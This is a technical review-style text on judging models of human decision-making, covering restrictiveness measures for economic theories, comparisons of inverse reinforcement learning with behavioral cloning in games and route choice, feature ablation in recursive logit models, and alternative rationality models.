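A restrictiveness of 0 means that the model can fit any behavior, and 1 means that it fits arbitrary behavior no better than the baseline does. The measure uses approximate fit because counting exact fits can mislead. In the paper's example, one model requires the second of two numbers to exceed the first, and another allows only pairs that fall in alternate squares of a fine checkerboard. Both models allow exactly half of all possible pairs, but every pair is close to one that the checkerboard model allows, so its restrictiveness is 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first model.

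The paper compares prospect theory with disappointment aversion on 25 of the lotteries above, all involving gains. In disappointment aversion, people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the sure amount of money they consider equal in value to the lottery. A pattern of valuations was conceivable if each valuation lay between the lottery's two prizes and better lotteries had higher valuations.

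| Model | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |

A restrictiveness of 0.28 means that prospect theory closes 72% of the gap on invented data. It closes 95% on real data, which is clearly better, but less impressive than it would be if the theory fit invented data poorly. Disappointment aversion closes 53% of the gap on invented data but only 27% on real data, so it fits people worse than it fits random patterns.

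The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to how restrictive it is. The paper finds that in the matrix games, the one-parameter Boltzmann-rational model is about as restrictive as its two-parameter extension to a cognitive hierarchy. Parameters within the same model can also have very different effects. In prospect theory, the parameter that bends the probability weights improves completeness a great deal and reduces restrictiveness only slightly, while the one that raises or lowers all the weights greatly reduces restrictiveness for little gain in completeness.

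Restrictiveness depends on the situations and on the invented data. In the 2020 version, prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.29 on the same lotteries and 0.50 on lotteries with three outcomes. Replacing the uniform distribution with 100 slightly different ones produced values from 0.17 to 0.41. The paper describes the conclusion as robust, and prospect theory does stay fairly flexible throughout, but a difference of 0.1 between two models would mean little unless both were evaluated on the same invented data.

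Both measures use the model's best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead draws the parameters from a distribution based on earlier studies, so they don't depend on the data being predicted. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility theory 85% and disappointment aversion 3%. With parameters drawn this way, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. An analyst could test a route model similarly by taking the trade-off between minutes and dollars from earlier studies and scoring the model's predictions of new drivers' choices. Good predictions would be hard to attribute to flexibility, because the weights would not have been fitted to those drivers.

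## Comparing with models that predict behavior without a reward

A direct behavior model predicts actions from states without a reward. Analysts usually build one by behavioral cloning, which means training a classifier to predict the person's actions from recorded states. The model helps estimate the noise ceiling and is also a natural baseline for a reward model. If it predicts better than the reward model from the same information, some part of the reward or the planning rule is wrong, or the analyst has fitted the reward model badly.

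The comparison can't show that no reward explains the behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting a direct behavior model by likelihood is equivalent to IRL with a particular set of rewards. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and let

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s)

If the reward is r(s, a) = log π(a | s)/β, the exponentials of βr sum to 1 in every state. The soft value of every state is then zero, Q equals r, and the softmax rule returns the policy π. This reward only restates the policy, and it yields the same policy in any environment. A gap between the reward model and a model without a reward is therefore always evidence about the rewards the analyst allowed, not about rewards in general.

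### Giving both models the same information

A neural network that sees the weather, the driver's identity and yesterday's route should predict better than a reward model that sees only minutes and tolls, so its better score is little evidence about planning. The analyst should give both models the same recorded state, the same fitting data and the same freedom to vary between people, and should tune and calibrate both with equal care. The comparison should also include a very simple model without a reward, because a neural network can lose to the reward model by overfitting.

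Unlike the direct model, the reward model needs transition probabilities or a simulator to determine where actions lead. The analyst can't remove this difference but can report it.

The reward model and the behavioral cloning model can also be fitted by different criteria. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the usual feature-matching form of IRL agrees with maximum likelihood given unlimited data, and also on finite data if outcomes are deterministic. If outcomes are random, the feature-matching loss also depends on which transitions happened to be recorded. Behavioral cloning maximizes the likelihood directly, so part of a small gap between the models may come from the criterion. Refitting the reward by maximum likelihood rules out that explanation, but the problem is then generally no longer convex, so the algorithm may stop at a poor solution.

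### When a reward should help

A reward model usually has fewer parameters to estimate than a model that predicts behavior directly. Under the approximation behind AIC, estimating m parameters from n independent trips lowers the expected log-likelihood on new data by about m/(2n) nats per trip, compared with the model's best possible parameters. Suppose a reward model with 5 weights has the wrong planning rule, so even its best fit is 0.5 nats per trip away from drivers' real behavior, while a direct model with 500 parameters could match that behavior exactly.

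| Trips in the fitting data | Loss of the reward model, relative to the truth | Loss of the direct model, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 2.50 |
| 495 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The approximation is rough when trips are few, and regularization would help the larger model. But more data will eventually favor the direct model whenever the planning rule is wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for linear rewards the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They cite the same rate for behavioral cloning, measured with a related distance, when the true policy is among the candidates. Knowing the environment therefore doesn't make the loss shrink at a faster rate, so the reward model's advantage with few demonstrations must come mainly from having less to estimate.

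Rewards should also help when conditions change, provided people plan the way the reward model assumes. Suppose drivers value a bridge 2.2 units more than a tunnel and β = 1, so 90% take the bridge. The city adds a $4 toll to the bridge. A reward model that has learned a weight of −0.5 per dollar from other roads lowers its prediction to 55%, while a direct model that has never seen the bridge's toll change still predicts 90%. If drivers respond as the reward model predicts, its average log-likelihood per driver is −0.69, compared with −1.09 for the direct model. If drivers haven't noticed the toll and 90% still take the bridge, the reward model scores −0.62 and the direct model −0.33.

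*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity models, makes a similar distinction. It recommends behavioral cloning for predicting the next road or mode of travel when conditions stay close to those in the data, and reward learning when destinations, networks or constraints change but some part of the reward is expected to stay fixed. It also warns against using a cloned policy to judge how well off people are, even if it predicts well, because the policy contains no reward.

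Cloning has another weakness that one-step scores don't measure. In a simulated trip, one mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the fitting data, where further mistakes are more likely. Even if the chance of error stayed at 1% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error would be only 61%. The review mentions a remedy called DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches, but analysts working with old travel records can rarely ask the travelers what they would have done in those states.

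### Crossing a road and overtaking on a highway

Kim and colleagues used their pedestrian-crossing and highway games to compare direct models with reward models. In the crossing game, 52 players guided a figure across roads full of cars within 30 seconds. They earned points for progress and finishing early, and lost points for collisions. In the highway game, 47 players drove along a three-lane highway and earned points more quickly at higher speeds. Each game has five actions. The recorded state has 113 numbers in the crossing game and 11 in the highway game.

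The researchers fitted separate models to each person, using 5,803 crossing episodes and 4,089 highway episodes in all, and tested them on the withheld maps and traffic scenarios. Their own model, SC-AIRL, is a form of adversarial IRL with limited foresight. It learns one reward per person and four policies that each sum this reward over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing game and from 12 to 24 on the highway. A separate network, the router, mixes the four policies in proportions that depend on the state.

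The table gives each model's loss in nats per action. Loss is the negative log score, so lower is better. The rows for uniform guessing and fixed frequencies were added for this report, calculated from the number of actions and the players' reported action shares.

| Model | Crossing: loss | Crossing: accuracy | Highway: loss | Highway: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without a reward* | | | | |
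| Behavioral cloning | 0.948 | 0.689 | 0.617 | 0.794 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 1.170 | 0.485 | 0.674 | 0.794 |
| Fixed action frequencies | at most 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.794 |
| Uniform guessing | 1.609 | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.20 |
| GAIL | 14.22 | 0.460 | 5.761 | 0.611 |
| Option-GAIL (several policies) | 15.54 | 0.363 | 15.35 | 0.172 |
| *With a reward* | | | | |
| SC-AIRL | 1.579 | 0.647 | 1.505 | 0.718 |
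| SC-AIRL, mixture fixed within each episode | 1.656 | 0.617 | 1.742 | 0.675 |
| One planning depth | 2.109 | 0.610 | 2.681 | 0.654 |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 15.67 | 0.549 | 4.422 | 0.629 |

The loss of 1.265 for fixed frequencies in the crossing game is an upper limit. Players moved up 41.4% of the time, did nothing 39.1% of the time, and took one of the other three actions the remaining 19.5% of the time. The loss is 1.265 if those three actions were equally common, and lower otherwise.

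As Kim and colleagues report, SC-AIRL is the best of the reward models, but its loss in the crossing game is 0.03 nats lower than that of uniform guessing and at least 0.3 nats higher than that of fixed frequencies. On the highway, its loss is about 0.73 nats higher than that of fixed frequencies. Behavioral cloning had a lower loss than SC-AIRL for all 52 people in the crossing game, by an average of 0.63 nats (95% interval 0.56 to 0.70). Accuracy alone would not show some of these differences, because highway players did nothing on 79.4% of steps. Always predicting "nothing" is therefore as accurate as behavioral cloning, although cloning's loss is 0.15 nats lower than that of fixed frequencies.

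Cloning also outperformed the IRL methods with less information. The IRL methods were trained in the game's simulator, and the researchers added part of the game's own scoring, such as a penalty for collisions, to the learned reward while training the policies. On the highway, the cloned policy also has fewer parameters (1,605) than SC-AIRL (14,101).

### Where the reward models lost

The size of the gap is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems. GAIL recovers no reward, yet its loss in the crossing game is nearly as bad as that of standard adversarial IRL, which suggests that the adversarial training they share is responsible. Standard adversarial IRL ranked the right action first on 55% of steps. If those steps had added nothing to the loss, the others would have averaged about 35 nats each, which corresponds to giving the right action a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

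A crude correction shows how much of the gap comes from misplaced confidence. It keeps only each model's first choice, gives that choice a probability equal to the model's accuracy, and divides the remainder equally among the other four actions. In the crossing game, the loss is then at most 1.31 for standard adversarial IRL, 1.14 for SC-AIRL and 1.05 for behavioral cloning. SC-AIRL now has a slightly lower loss than the time-to-collision rule and closes most of its gap with behavioral cloning. On the highway, the same correction gives SC-AIRL a loss of 0.99, still worse than fixed frequencies. A real test would set these probabilities on validation data, but the result would probably be similar because each model needs only one number.

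SC-AIRL's planning assumptions explain less of its improvement than its name suggests. In one highway training run, standard adversarial IRL had a loss of 4.385, and a policy with a single planning depth had a loss of 2.692. Averaging four policies equally lowered the loss to 1.534, and letting their weights depend on the state lowered it only to 1.442. Averaging protects against confident mistakes whether or not people differ in how far ahead they plan, so the drop from 2.692 to 1.534 is weak evidence about human planning. The final drop of 0.09 is better evidence, and it appeared for 43 of the 47 drivers.

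Kim and colleagues also relate the inferred planning depth to questionnaires. In the crossing game, people whose inferred depth varied more reported less anxiety (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033), but the correlation fell to −0.225 (p = 0.108) when the researchers controlled for the player's score. The result also depends heavily on how long they trained the router. The correlation was −0.08 at the training length that predicted best (loss 1.500) and −0.34 at the longest, where the loss rose to 2.197. Because the correlation was strongest when the model predicted worst, it needs confirmation from new data. A second result, linking motor impulsivity to a change in depth near other cars, was clear on the highway after controlling for the score (p = 0.003) but not in the crossing game (p = 0.080).

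Simulated episodes rank the models differently from one-step losses. People succeeded in 52% of the withheld crossing episodes. Compared with people, simulated players succeeded 14 percentage points less often under behavioral cloning, 8 points more often under SC-AIRL and 27 points more often under standard adversarial IRL. Simulated players almost never succeeded under the time-to-collision rule, although it has the second-best loss of the fitted models. The added penalty for collisions may explain why the IRL players succeeded more often than people. With eight test episodes per person, even a perfect model would miss a person's success rate by about 12 points, so averages across people are more informative than the typical error for one person.

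The learned rewards differed much less between methods than the losses. Across states and actions in the crossing game, each person's reward from SC-AIRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 with the reward from standard adversarial IRL, although the losses differed by 14 nats. Repeated runs of the same method gave rewards with correlations of about 0.80 for SC-AIRL and 0.85 for standard adversarial IRL, so changing the method altered the reward only slightly more than rerunning it. On the highway, the correlation between methods was 0.86. A very bad predictive score can therefore come from a bad policy, even when the reward is much the same. The agreement between methods doesn't show that the reward is correct, because both use the same data, kind of reward network and added penalties. Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward as a description of one person in one environment, not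 as the true reward.

In theory, a reward should help most when data are scarce or the rules change after fitting, and neither game tests these conditions. Half the players in the crossing game had more than 4,500 recorded states in their fitting data, and the withheld maps follow the same rules as the others. Cloning overfit more than standard adversarial IRL. In one run, its loss rose from 0.735 on the fitting maps to 0.940 on the withheld ones, but it still predicted behavior on the withheld maps much better than adversarial IRL did. A more relevant test would fit both models to ten episodes per person, or change the cars' speeds or the penalty for a collision after fitting.

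### Taxi routes and clinical decisions

Route choice comes closer to those conditions, and in the Shanghai taxi comparison adversarial IRL did beat behavioral cloning, unlike in the two games. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, the rewards and policies both depend on the trip's context, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* reports that the method can predict routes to destinations absent from the fitting data. A plausible reason is that a taxi driver's best next turn depends on the destination, so a reward lets trips to one place inform predictions about another. In the crossing game the goal never changes, and a direct model can learn the response to each situation separately. The two studies also differ in their data, features and training, so this explanation is a guess.

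A doctor orders a test because of what she believes about the patient, but clinical records contain the results she saw and not her belief. A direct model given the whole history can partly reconstruct that belief, while a reward model given only the latest result cannot. A fair comparison therefore gives the reward model a belief calculated from the same history.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) build models in which a person may update beliefs wrongly and have limited capacity to process information. They classify behavioral cloning as purely descriptive because it records what people do without assuming a purpose. They also argue that a reward alone can't show how aggressive or flexible a clinician's decisions are. Their framework projects observed behavior onto the behaviors that a chosen set of interpretable parameters can produce. The difference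 in score between the projected behavior and a cloned policy is one measure of what the projection loses. Some loss is acceptable when the aim is to understand clinicians rather than copy them. But if the loss is large, a parameter labeled "flexibility" may mostly reflect the model's poor fit.

### Using a neural network to find what a planning model misses

Four-in-a-row is a board game that requires players to think several moves ahead. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* describes the standard model of human play, which scores a position by combining simple features, such as two adjacent pieces with empty squares around them, and searches ahead by exploring the most promising moves first.

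*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trained networks on a very large set of human moves, both to estimate the noise ceiling and to guide improvements to this planning model. The game suits the method because it has many different positions, the features that matter are hard to guess, and the existing model already explains play well enough to be worth refining. An analyst with a reward model can use a direct model in the same way:

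1. Fit both models to the same games and score every move in a separate set of games.
2. Sort the moves by how much better the network predicted them.
3. Look for what the moves at the top of the list have in common.
4. Add the suspected feature or planning limit to the reward model and refit it.
5. Compare the old and new reward models on games that played no part in the search.

If the network's advantage comes mostly from first moves, players may have favorite openings, which a deeper search would not explain. If it comes from positions where the opponent is about to win, the planning model may be giving too little weight to threats. The last step matters because anyone who reads hundreds of badly predicted moves will find some pattern in them.

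The list may also have no pattern that people can interpret. A network can predict slightly better everywhere by combining many weak cues, and the analyst then knows how much the planning model misses but not what to add to it.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur applies direct prediction to much of experimental psychology. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur was trained on more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that it outperformed every specialized model it was compared with. Its creators presented it as a unified model of human cognition in 2024 but tempered that claim in the version published in 2025.

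Orr and colleagues dispute even the milder claim, because they think Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior that leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that a general-purpose language model, Llama Maverick, predicted choices almost as well as Centaur, with a difference in loss of about 0.028 (p ≈ 0.095). In one decision task, every language model the paper evaluated had a lower loss than the specialized cognitive model, whose loss was about 0.61. The paper argues that if so many systems can predict the choices, predicting them well shows competence at the task but doesn't show that a system works as the human mind does.

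A p-value of 0.095 is weak support for a tie, since it is compatible with a small real advantage for Centaur. The broader argument is sound, but it applies equally to reward models, because predicting held-out choices well doesn't show that people compute the model's values. Centaur also remains useful as a benchmark. When it beats a specialized model that has the same information, people's choices contain a regularity that the specialized model misses, regardless of how Centaur works internally. But if a language model reads a participant's earlier choices while the specialized model uses the same parameters for everyone, some of the lead comes from learning about the individual.

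### Finding the source of a gap

An analyst can narrow down why a reward model predicts worse than a direct model by giving the direct model more information in stages. Suppose a route model with rewards for time and tolls has the first score below, and the analyst then fits three direct models to the same trips.

| Model | Score per action |
|---|---|
| Reward for time and tolls | −0.60 |
| Direct model, given the times and tolls of all the roads ahead | −0.55 |
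| Direct model, given every recorded variable | −0.48 |
| Direct model, also given the driver's previous trips | −0.41 |

The first difference, 0.05, suggests a problem with the assumptions about planning or the shape of the reward, because the direct model uses the same features but can combine them differently. Drivers may look only two junctions ahead, or may mind the tenth minute of delay more than the first. The next 0.07 suggests missing features, such as scenery or the number of turns. It could also come from planning if, for example, drivers use the time of day to anticipate traffic that the model's transition probabilities ignore.

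The last 0.07 is consistent with habit, but also with other causes. A driver who took the bridge yesterday may take it again today because she dislikes tunnels, or because the tunnel is closed and nobody recorded the closure. Giving each driver her own weights accounts for lasting tastes, but separating habit from the other causes usually requires a change in the environment. If a faster road opens and drivers who know about it keep to their old route for weeks, habit or the effort of switching becomes a more likely explanation than a preference for the old road.

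A reward model can represent habit if the state includes the previous action and the reward penalizes the driver for changing it. This may completely close the gap in predictive accuracy, but the analyst still has to decide whether the new term represents something the driver wants or a limit on how she chooses. Both interpretations can predict identical trips.

A reward model may tie with a direct model only because the direct model is poor. In the games, a comparison against GAIL alone would have made SC-AIRL look excellent. A tie is more informative if the direct model clearly outperforms fixed frequencies and comes close to a noise ceiling estimated from repeated choices.

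## Comparing sets of reward features

When a direct model shows that a reward model is missing something, the analyst may suspect a feature, such as scenery or the number of turns. Removing a feature from a model, or adding one, and measuring the change in predictive score is called ablation. A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the rationality model, the discount factor γ, the transition probabilities and the actions available in each state.
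2. List the candidate feature sets before looking at any test score.
3. Refit every weight for each set, using the same fitting data. If the weights have a fixed size, refit β too.
4. Score all the models on the same held-out actions and compare them by their paired differences, totaled by person.
5. Repeat the comparison under a second rationality model, for instance with ordinary values in place of soft values.

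The last step checks whether a feature helps only because it compensates for a wrong assumption about how people choose.

The set of available actions can also affect the fitted weights. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, simulated trips on a small network with 15 routes, where the true weight on travel time was −2. A logit model fitted with all 15 routes as options gave an estimate of −2.15, and one with 12 routes gave −2.06. With only five or eight routes, the fit failed to converge and stopped at weights far from the true ones. An analyst who changed both the list of routes and the features could not tell which change had affected the score.

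### Travel time and distance

Suppose drivers choosing between two roads put a weight of −0.09 on each minute and each kilometer, with β = 1. Across choices, the differences in time and in distance between the two roads each have a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is 0.975 because most roads have similar speeds. The table shows the results of fitting each model to plenty of data. The last column gives each model's prediction when roadworks add ten minutes to one of two otherwise equal roads.

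| Features | Weight per minute | Weight per kilometer | Cost in nats per choice | Share taking the slowed road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and distance | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 | 29% |
| Time only | −0.18 | none | 0.001 | 14% |
| Distance only | none | −0.18 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Neither | none | none | 0.08 | 50% |

Removing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both shows that at least one does, or that drivers respond to something closely related to them. On 2,000 independent held-out choices, the drop of 0.001 from removing one feature has a standard error of about 0.001, while the drop of 0.08 from removing both has a standard error of about 0.008. The data therefore support including at least one of the two features, but don't determine precisely how the weight divides between them. When the model is fitted to 2,000 choices, each weight has a standard error of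 about 0.04, but their sum has a standard error of only about 0.01. Features this closely correlated should be removed together as well as one at a time.

When distance is missing, the weight on time absorbs its effect. In a linear approximation, the new weight on time is the old one plus the omitted weight times the slope of distance on time:

−0.09 + (−0.09 × 0.975) = −0.18

The model that uses only travel time predicts ordinary trips almost perfectly, but its estimate of how much people dislike a minute's delay is twice the true value. The error shows up when time changes and distance doesn't, as with the roadworks. Better data would include more trips where time and distance don't rise together, such as choices between a short, slow road and a long, fast one.

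The analyst needs to refit the time weight after removing distance. Setting the distance weight to zero while leaving the time weight at −0.09 lowers held-out log-likelihood by 0.018 nats, compared with 0.001 after refitting. Most of the larger drop comes from not refitting the time weight, and it would make distance look far more important to prediction than it is.

### Overlapping routes in a Swedish town

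Transport researchers have run this kind of comparison on real car trips with the recursive logit, which Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) introduced in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*. In this model, a driver uses undiscounted soft values to choose one road link at a time until reaching the destination. Zimmermann and Frejinger note that the model is equivalent to the entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi drivers. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) says the recursive logit remains influential because it needs no list of routes.

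Soft values increase with the number of branches, so the model gives too much probability to routes that overlap. If one route leaves to the left, two nearly identical ones leave to the right, and all three are equally good, each gets a probability of 1/3, although we would expect about half the drivers to go left. A common correction in models of choice among whole routes is the path size, which *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses for cyclists. For every link on a route, the analyst divides the link's share of the route's length by the number of listed routes that use the link, then adds up the results. The left route has a path size of 1, and the right-hand routes have path sizes of about 1/2 each. Adding the log of the path size to each route's value gives probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

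Path size describes a whole route, whereas the reward in a recursive model must add up over links. Fosgerau and colleagues therefore proposed link size, the traffic expected on each link under a recursive logit with preset weights. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) points out that the analyst has to choose those weights and recompute link size for every pair of origin and destination.

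Mai (2016), in *A method of integrating correlation structures for a generalized recursive route choice*, tested link size on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden. The road network has 7,459 links, and the trips contain more than 37,000 link choices. The other reward features were travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for each link, which penalizes routes with many crossings. For each of 20 random splits, Mai fitted the models to 80% of the trips and scored them on the rest. Mai ran the comparison with two rationality models. In the nested model, the amount of randomness differs from link to link. The cross-nested model also allows the unseen shocks to different roads at a junction to be correlated. The table gives the average loss in nats per trip, where lower is better.

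| Rationality model | Without link size in the reward | With link size in the reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 3.34 | 3.21 | 0.13 |
| Cross-nested | 3.17 | 3.07 | 0.10 |

Adding link size improves held-out log-likelihood under both models. A trip has about 20 choices, so the gain is only 0.005 to 0.006 nats per choice, but it is unlikely to be due to the particular split. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau, 2015) reports a similar test with 40 splits of the same data, in which the differences between models hardly varied. This consistency doesn't replace a standard error, because all 40 splits reuse the same trips.

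The ablation also removes link size only from the reward, so in the models "without link size" it still helps to set how random the choices are at each link. The gain therefore measures what link size adds to the reward when the rationality model already uses it. Mai and colleagues warn that the two uses draw on the same variation in the data and can be hard to separate, though they found no such problem in Borlänge. The cross-nested model without link size in the reward predicts better than the nested model with it, so a more flexible noise model can partly compensate for a missing reward feature.

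Adding link size also changed the other weights. In the nested model, the weight on travel time went from −1.854 to −2.139. Part of that shift may be a change of scale, so the ratios between weights are more informative. The penalty for a left turn barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.35 units of travel time, while the penalty for each extra link fell by a quarter, from 0.139 to 0.105. Switching to the cross-nested model lowered the link penalty much more, to about 0.05 with or without link size. An analyst studying how much drivers dislike crossings would therefore learn more from the second rationality model than from the link-size ablation.

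Link size is included to correct the assumption that overlapping routes have independent shocks, so its fitted weight of −0.155 in the nested model is not evidence that people dislike busy roads. A feature can improve predictions without being something people want. Mai and colleagues add that the correction works properly in a changed network only if the analyst recomputes link size. Keeping the old values after a bridge closes, for example, would predict the wrong pattern of detours.

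### Rival features, penalties and neural rewards

The Borlänge comparisons involve nested feature sets, where the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. This sense of "nested" is unrelated to the nested rationality model. Adding a feature can't lower the maximum likelihood on the fitting data, and a likelihood ratio test can assess whether the rise is larger than chance would produce. For the nested rationality model, Mai reports a test statistic of 471.8 for the single added weight, which is overwhelming evidence for including it if trips are independent. The held-out score needs no such test, and it can fall when a useless feature adds noise.

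Feature sets are non-nested when each contains something the other lacks. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) offers an alternative to link size, a penalty at each junction equal to a weight κ times the log of the number of roads leading out. In the example with three routes, κ = 1 gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as path size. The usual likelihood ratio test doesn't apply to a choice between link size and this penalty, but the paired held-out difference does. Fitting a third model with both features also helps. If it predicts held-out trips better than each of the others, both features contribute. If all three predict equally well, the features are substitutes in these data, and the analyst needs trips for which they give different predictions, such as trips through a junction with many exits that lead to quite separate routes.

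With dozens of candidate features, comparing every subset takes too many fits. Regularized selection instead fits all the features at once and penalizes large weights, using inner folds to choose the strength of the penalty. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, known as the lasso, sets some of them to exactly zero. The weights from a regularized fit don't show whether drivers care about time, distance or both. The lasso may keep one and drop the other because of small chance differences in the sample, while a penalty on the squared weights tends to split the effect evenly between them, even if drivers care only about time.

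The effect of a penalty, like that of a prior on the weights, depends on the units of each feature, so the analyst should first put the features on a common scale. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which makes people look more random than they are. Refitting the selected features to the fitting data alone, without the penalty, removes most of this distortion.

A neural network can also compute the reward, as in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*. Such a reward has no single weight on travel time to test, so the analyst tests whether the network needs a given input by removing it, retraining and retuning the network, and comparing held-out scores over several training runs. Scrambling an input without retraining the network is the same mistake as setting a weight to zero without refitting the model.

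The network may also reconstruct the missing input from the others. If one of its inputs identifies the road, the network can learn a separate reward for each road, and removing scenery will then lower the held-out likelihood only on roads withheld from fitting. An ablation of a neural reward is therefore more informative when the test set contains places that were not in the fitting data.

### Weights without a comparison

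In the balloon experiment, Liu and colleagues fitted only one set of eleven reward features and interpreted its weights. They concluded that risk-prone people decide mainly by the number of pumps so far, while risk-averse people rely more on whether the balloon burst at the same point in the previous trial and on where their trials usually end.

Several features overlap. One counts the pumps in the current trial, and another counts how often the person has been at this pump number before. Everybody passes through the early pumps and few people reach the late ones, so the second count falls as the first rises. Risk-prone participants had a larger weight on the first feature and a smaller one on the second. That pattern could reflect a difference between the groups, or an unstable division of weight between two related features. The researchers also grouped participants by how many times they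 pumped, so it is unsurprising that the models use the pump number differently across groups.

The hypothesis was that earlier trials affect the reward. A direct test would remove the ten features that carry information from earlier trials, refit the model with the one remaining feature, and compare the two models' held-out predictions for each person. It would then restore the history features in groups, such as previous bursts and average endings. With 23 people, the comparison would detect only fairly consistent differences. The count of earlier visits also needs its own test, with and without the pump number.

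### Choosing the number of rewards

A person may want different things at different times, and no set of features will correct a model with one fixed reward if the recorded state doesn't show which goal is active. Much of the work on this problem, reviewed in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), uses animals. Ashwood and colleagues (2022) modeled the reward as a smoothly changing mixture of several goal maps. Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead modeled the animal as switching between separate rewards, with the chance of a switch depending only on the current goal. Ke and colleagues (2025) let switching depend on the animal's location, and the reward depend on a short window of its history.

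Sheng and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the past, to assign a probability to each of K rewards at each step. They fitted the model to the behavior of ten thirsty mice exploring a labyrinth in the dark and to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The table gives the held-out log-likelihood per action from fivefold cross-validation.

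| Number of rewards K | Mice in a labyrinth (animal data) | People steering a robot arm (human data) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

The score rises with every added reward, so it can't determine how many to use. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. They argue that gains level off from four onward, but the fourth reward adds 0.059 nats, not much less than their three-reward model's 0.08-nat lead over the model of Ke and colleagues. For the robot data they chose four, because additional rewards split the recordings into segments too brief to name. These choices are reasonable for a readable description, but they are weak evidence that mice have three goals or that people steering a robot have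 four.

Part of the rise may come from leaked information about the action being predicted. In the labyrinth, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so the held-out score is contaminated if it uses the resulting probabilities. In an extreme case with four actions and four rewards, each reward could favor a different action. The network would then select the reward that favors the action in its input, and the score would approach zero, its best possible value, without any real prediction. With one reward there is nothing to select, so this advantage would tend to grow with K. A safe test would give the network only the current state and what happened before it.

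Even when the score is valid, extra rewards can improve it by fitting the effects of habits, errors in the rationality model or missing state variables. A better score also does not always mean a better estimate of each goal. In a simulated grid world with two known rewards, a model with two rewards predicted held-out behavior better than a model with one. Its average error was lower for one goal (5.60, compared with 6.74 for the one-reward model) but slightly higher for the other (2.40, compared with 2.06).

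In the human study of public-good games, held-out likelihood was highest with two intentions. If the score instead keeps rising as intentions are added, the analyst can choose the smallest number, K, whose score is within one standard error of the best. The standard error should be computed across people or animals, although the mouse data include only ten animals. The analyst can then check whether refitting the model to different individuals gives similar rewards.

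A simpler model might also explain the labyrinth data. Water was available at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to go elsewhere. A single reward could represent this if the state included the time since the last drink. If that model predicts as well as one with three rewards, the data don't show that the mouse switches goals.

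## Comparing models of human rationality

To test whether a bad fit comes from the rationality model, the analyst keeps the reward features fixed and tries other rationality models. The main alternatives to Boltzmann choice each change one part of its formulas.

### What each model changes

Some models change what people choose between. Ziebart's 2008 trajectory model counts two nearly identical routes as two separate options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, reduce the weight of routes that resemble many others:

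P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory, R is its total reward, and s measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. For one route to the left and two identical routes to the right, the formula gives the same probabilities as path size.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that a person picks a whole policy and keeps to it:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp(β J(π))

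J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π, and P₀ is the weight each policy has before the reward is taken into account. In the paper's example, a commuter takes a slower route four days in a row. Boltzmann choice with a known reward makes the same prediction for the fifth day as for the first. The policy distribution predicts the slower route again, because the first four days are evidence about which policy the commuter follows.

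Limited planning depth cuts off the recursion for the values. A person who looks h steps ahead uses

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₋₁(s′), with V₀ = 0

Suppose a left turn gives a reward of −1 now and −5 later, while a right turn gives −3 now and −1 later. With β = 1 and no discounting, a driver who plans the whole trip turns right with probability 0.88, while a driver who considers only the next road turns right with probability 0.12.

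Biased discounting changes the weight γᵈ on a reward d steps away. In the quasi-hyperbolic version, immediate rewards keep their full weight and all later ones are multiplied by an extra factor b. With b = 0.5 and γ close to 1, a person chooses a reward of 4 now over 6 one step later, but prefers the 6 when both are in the future. The analyst also has to decide whether to assume that people foresee this reversal when they plan.

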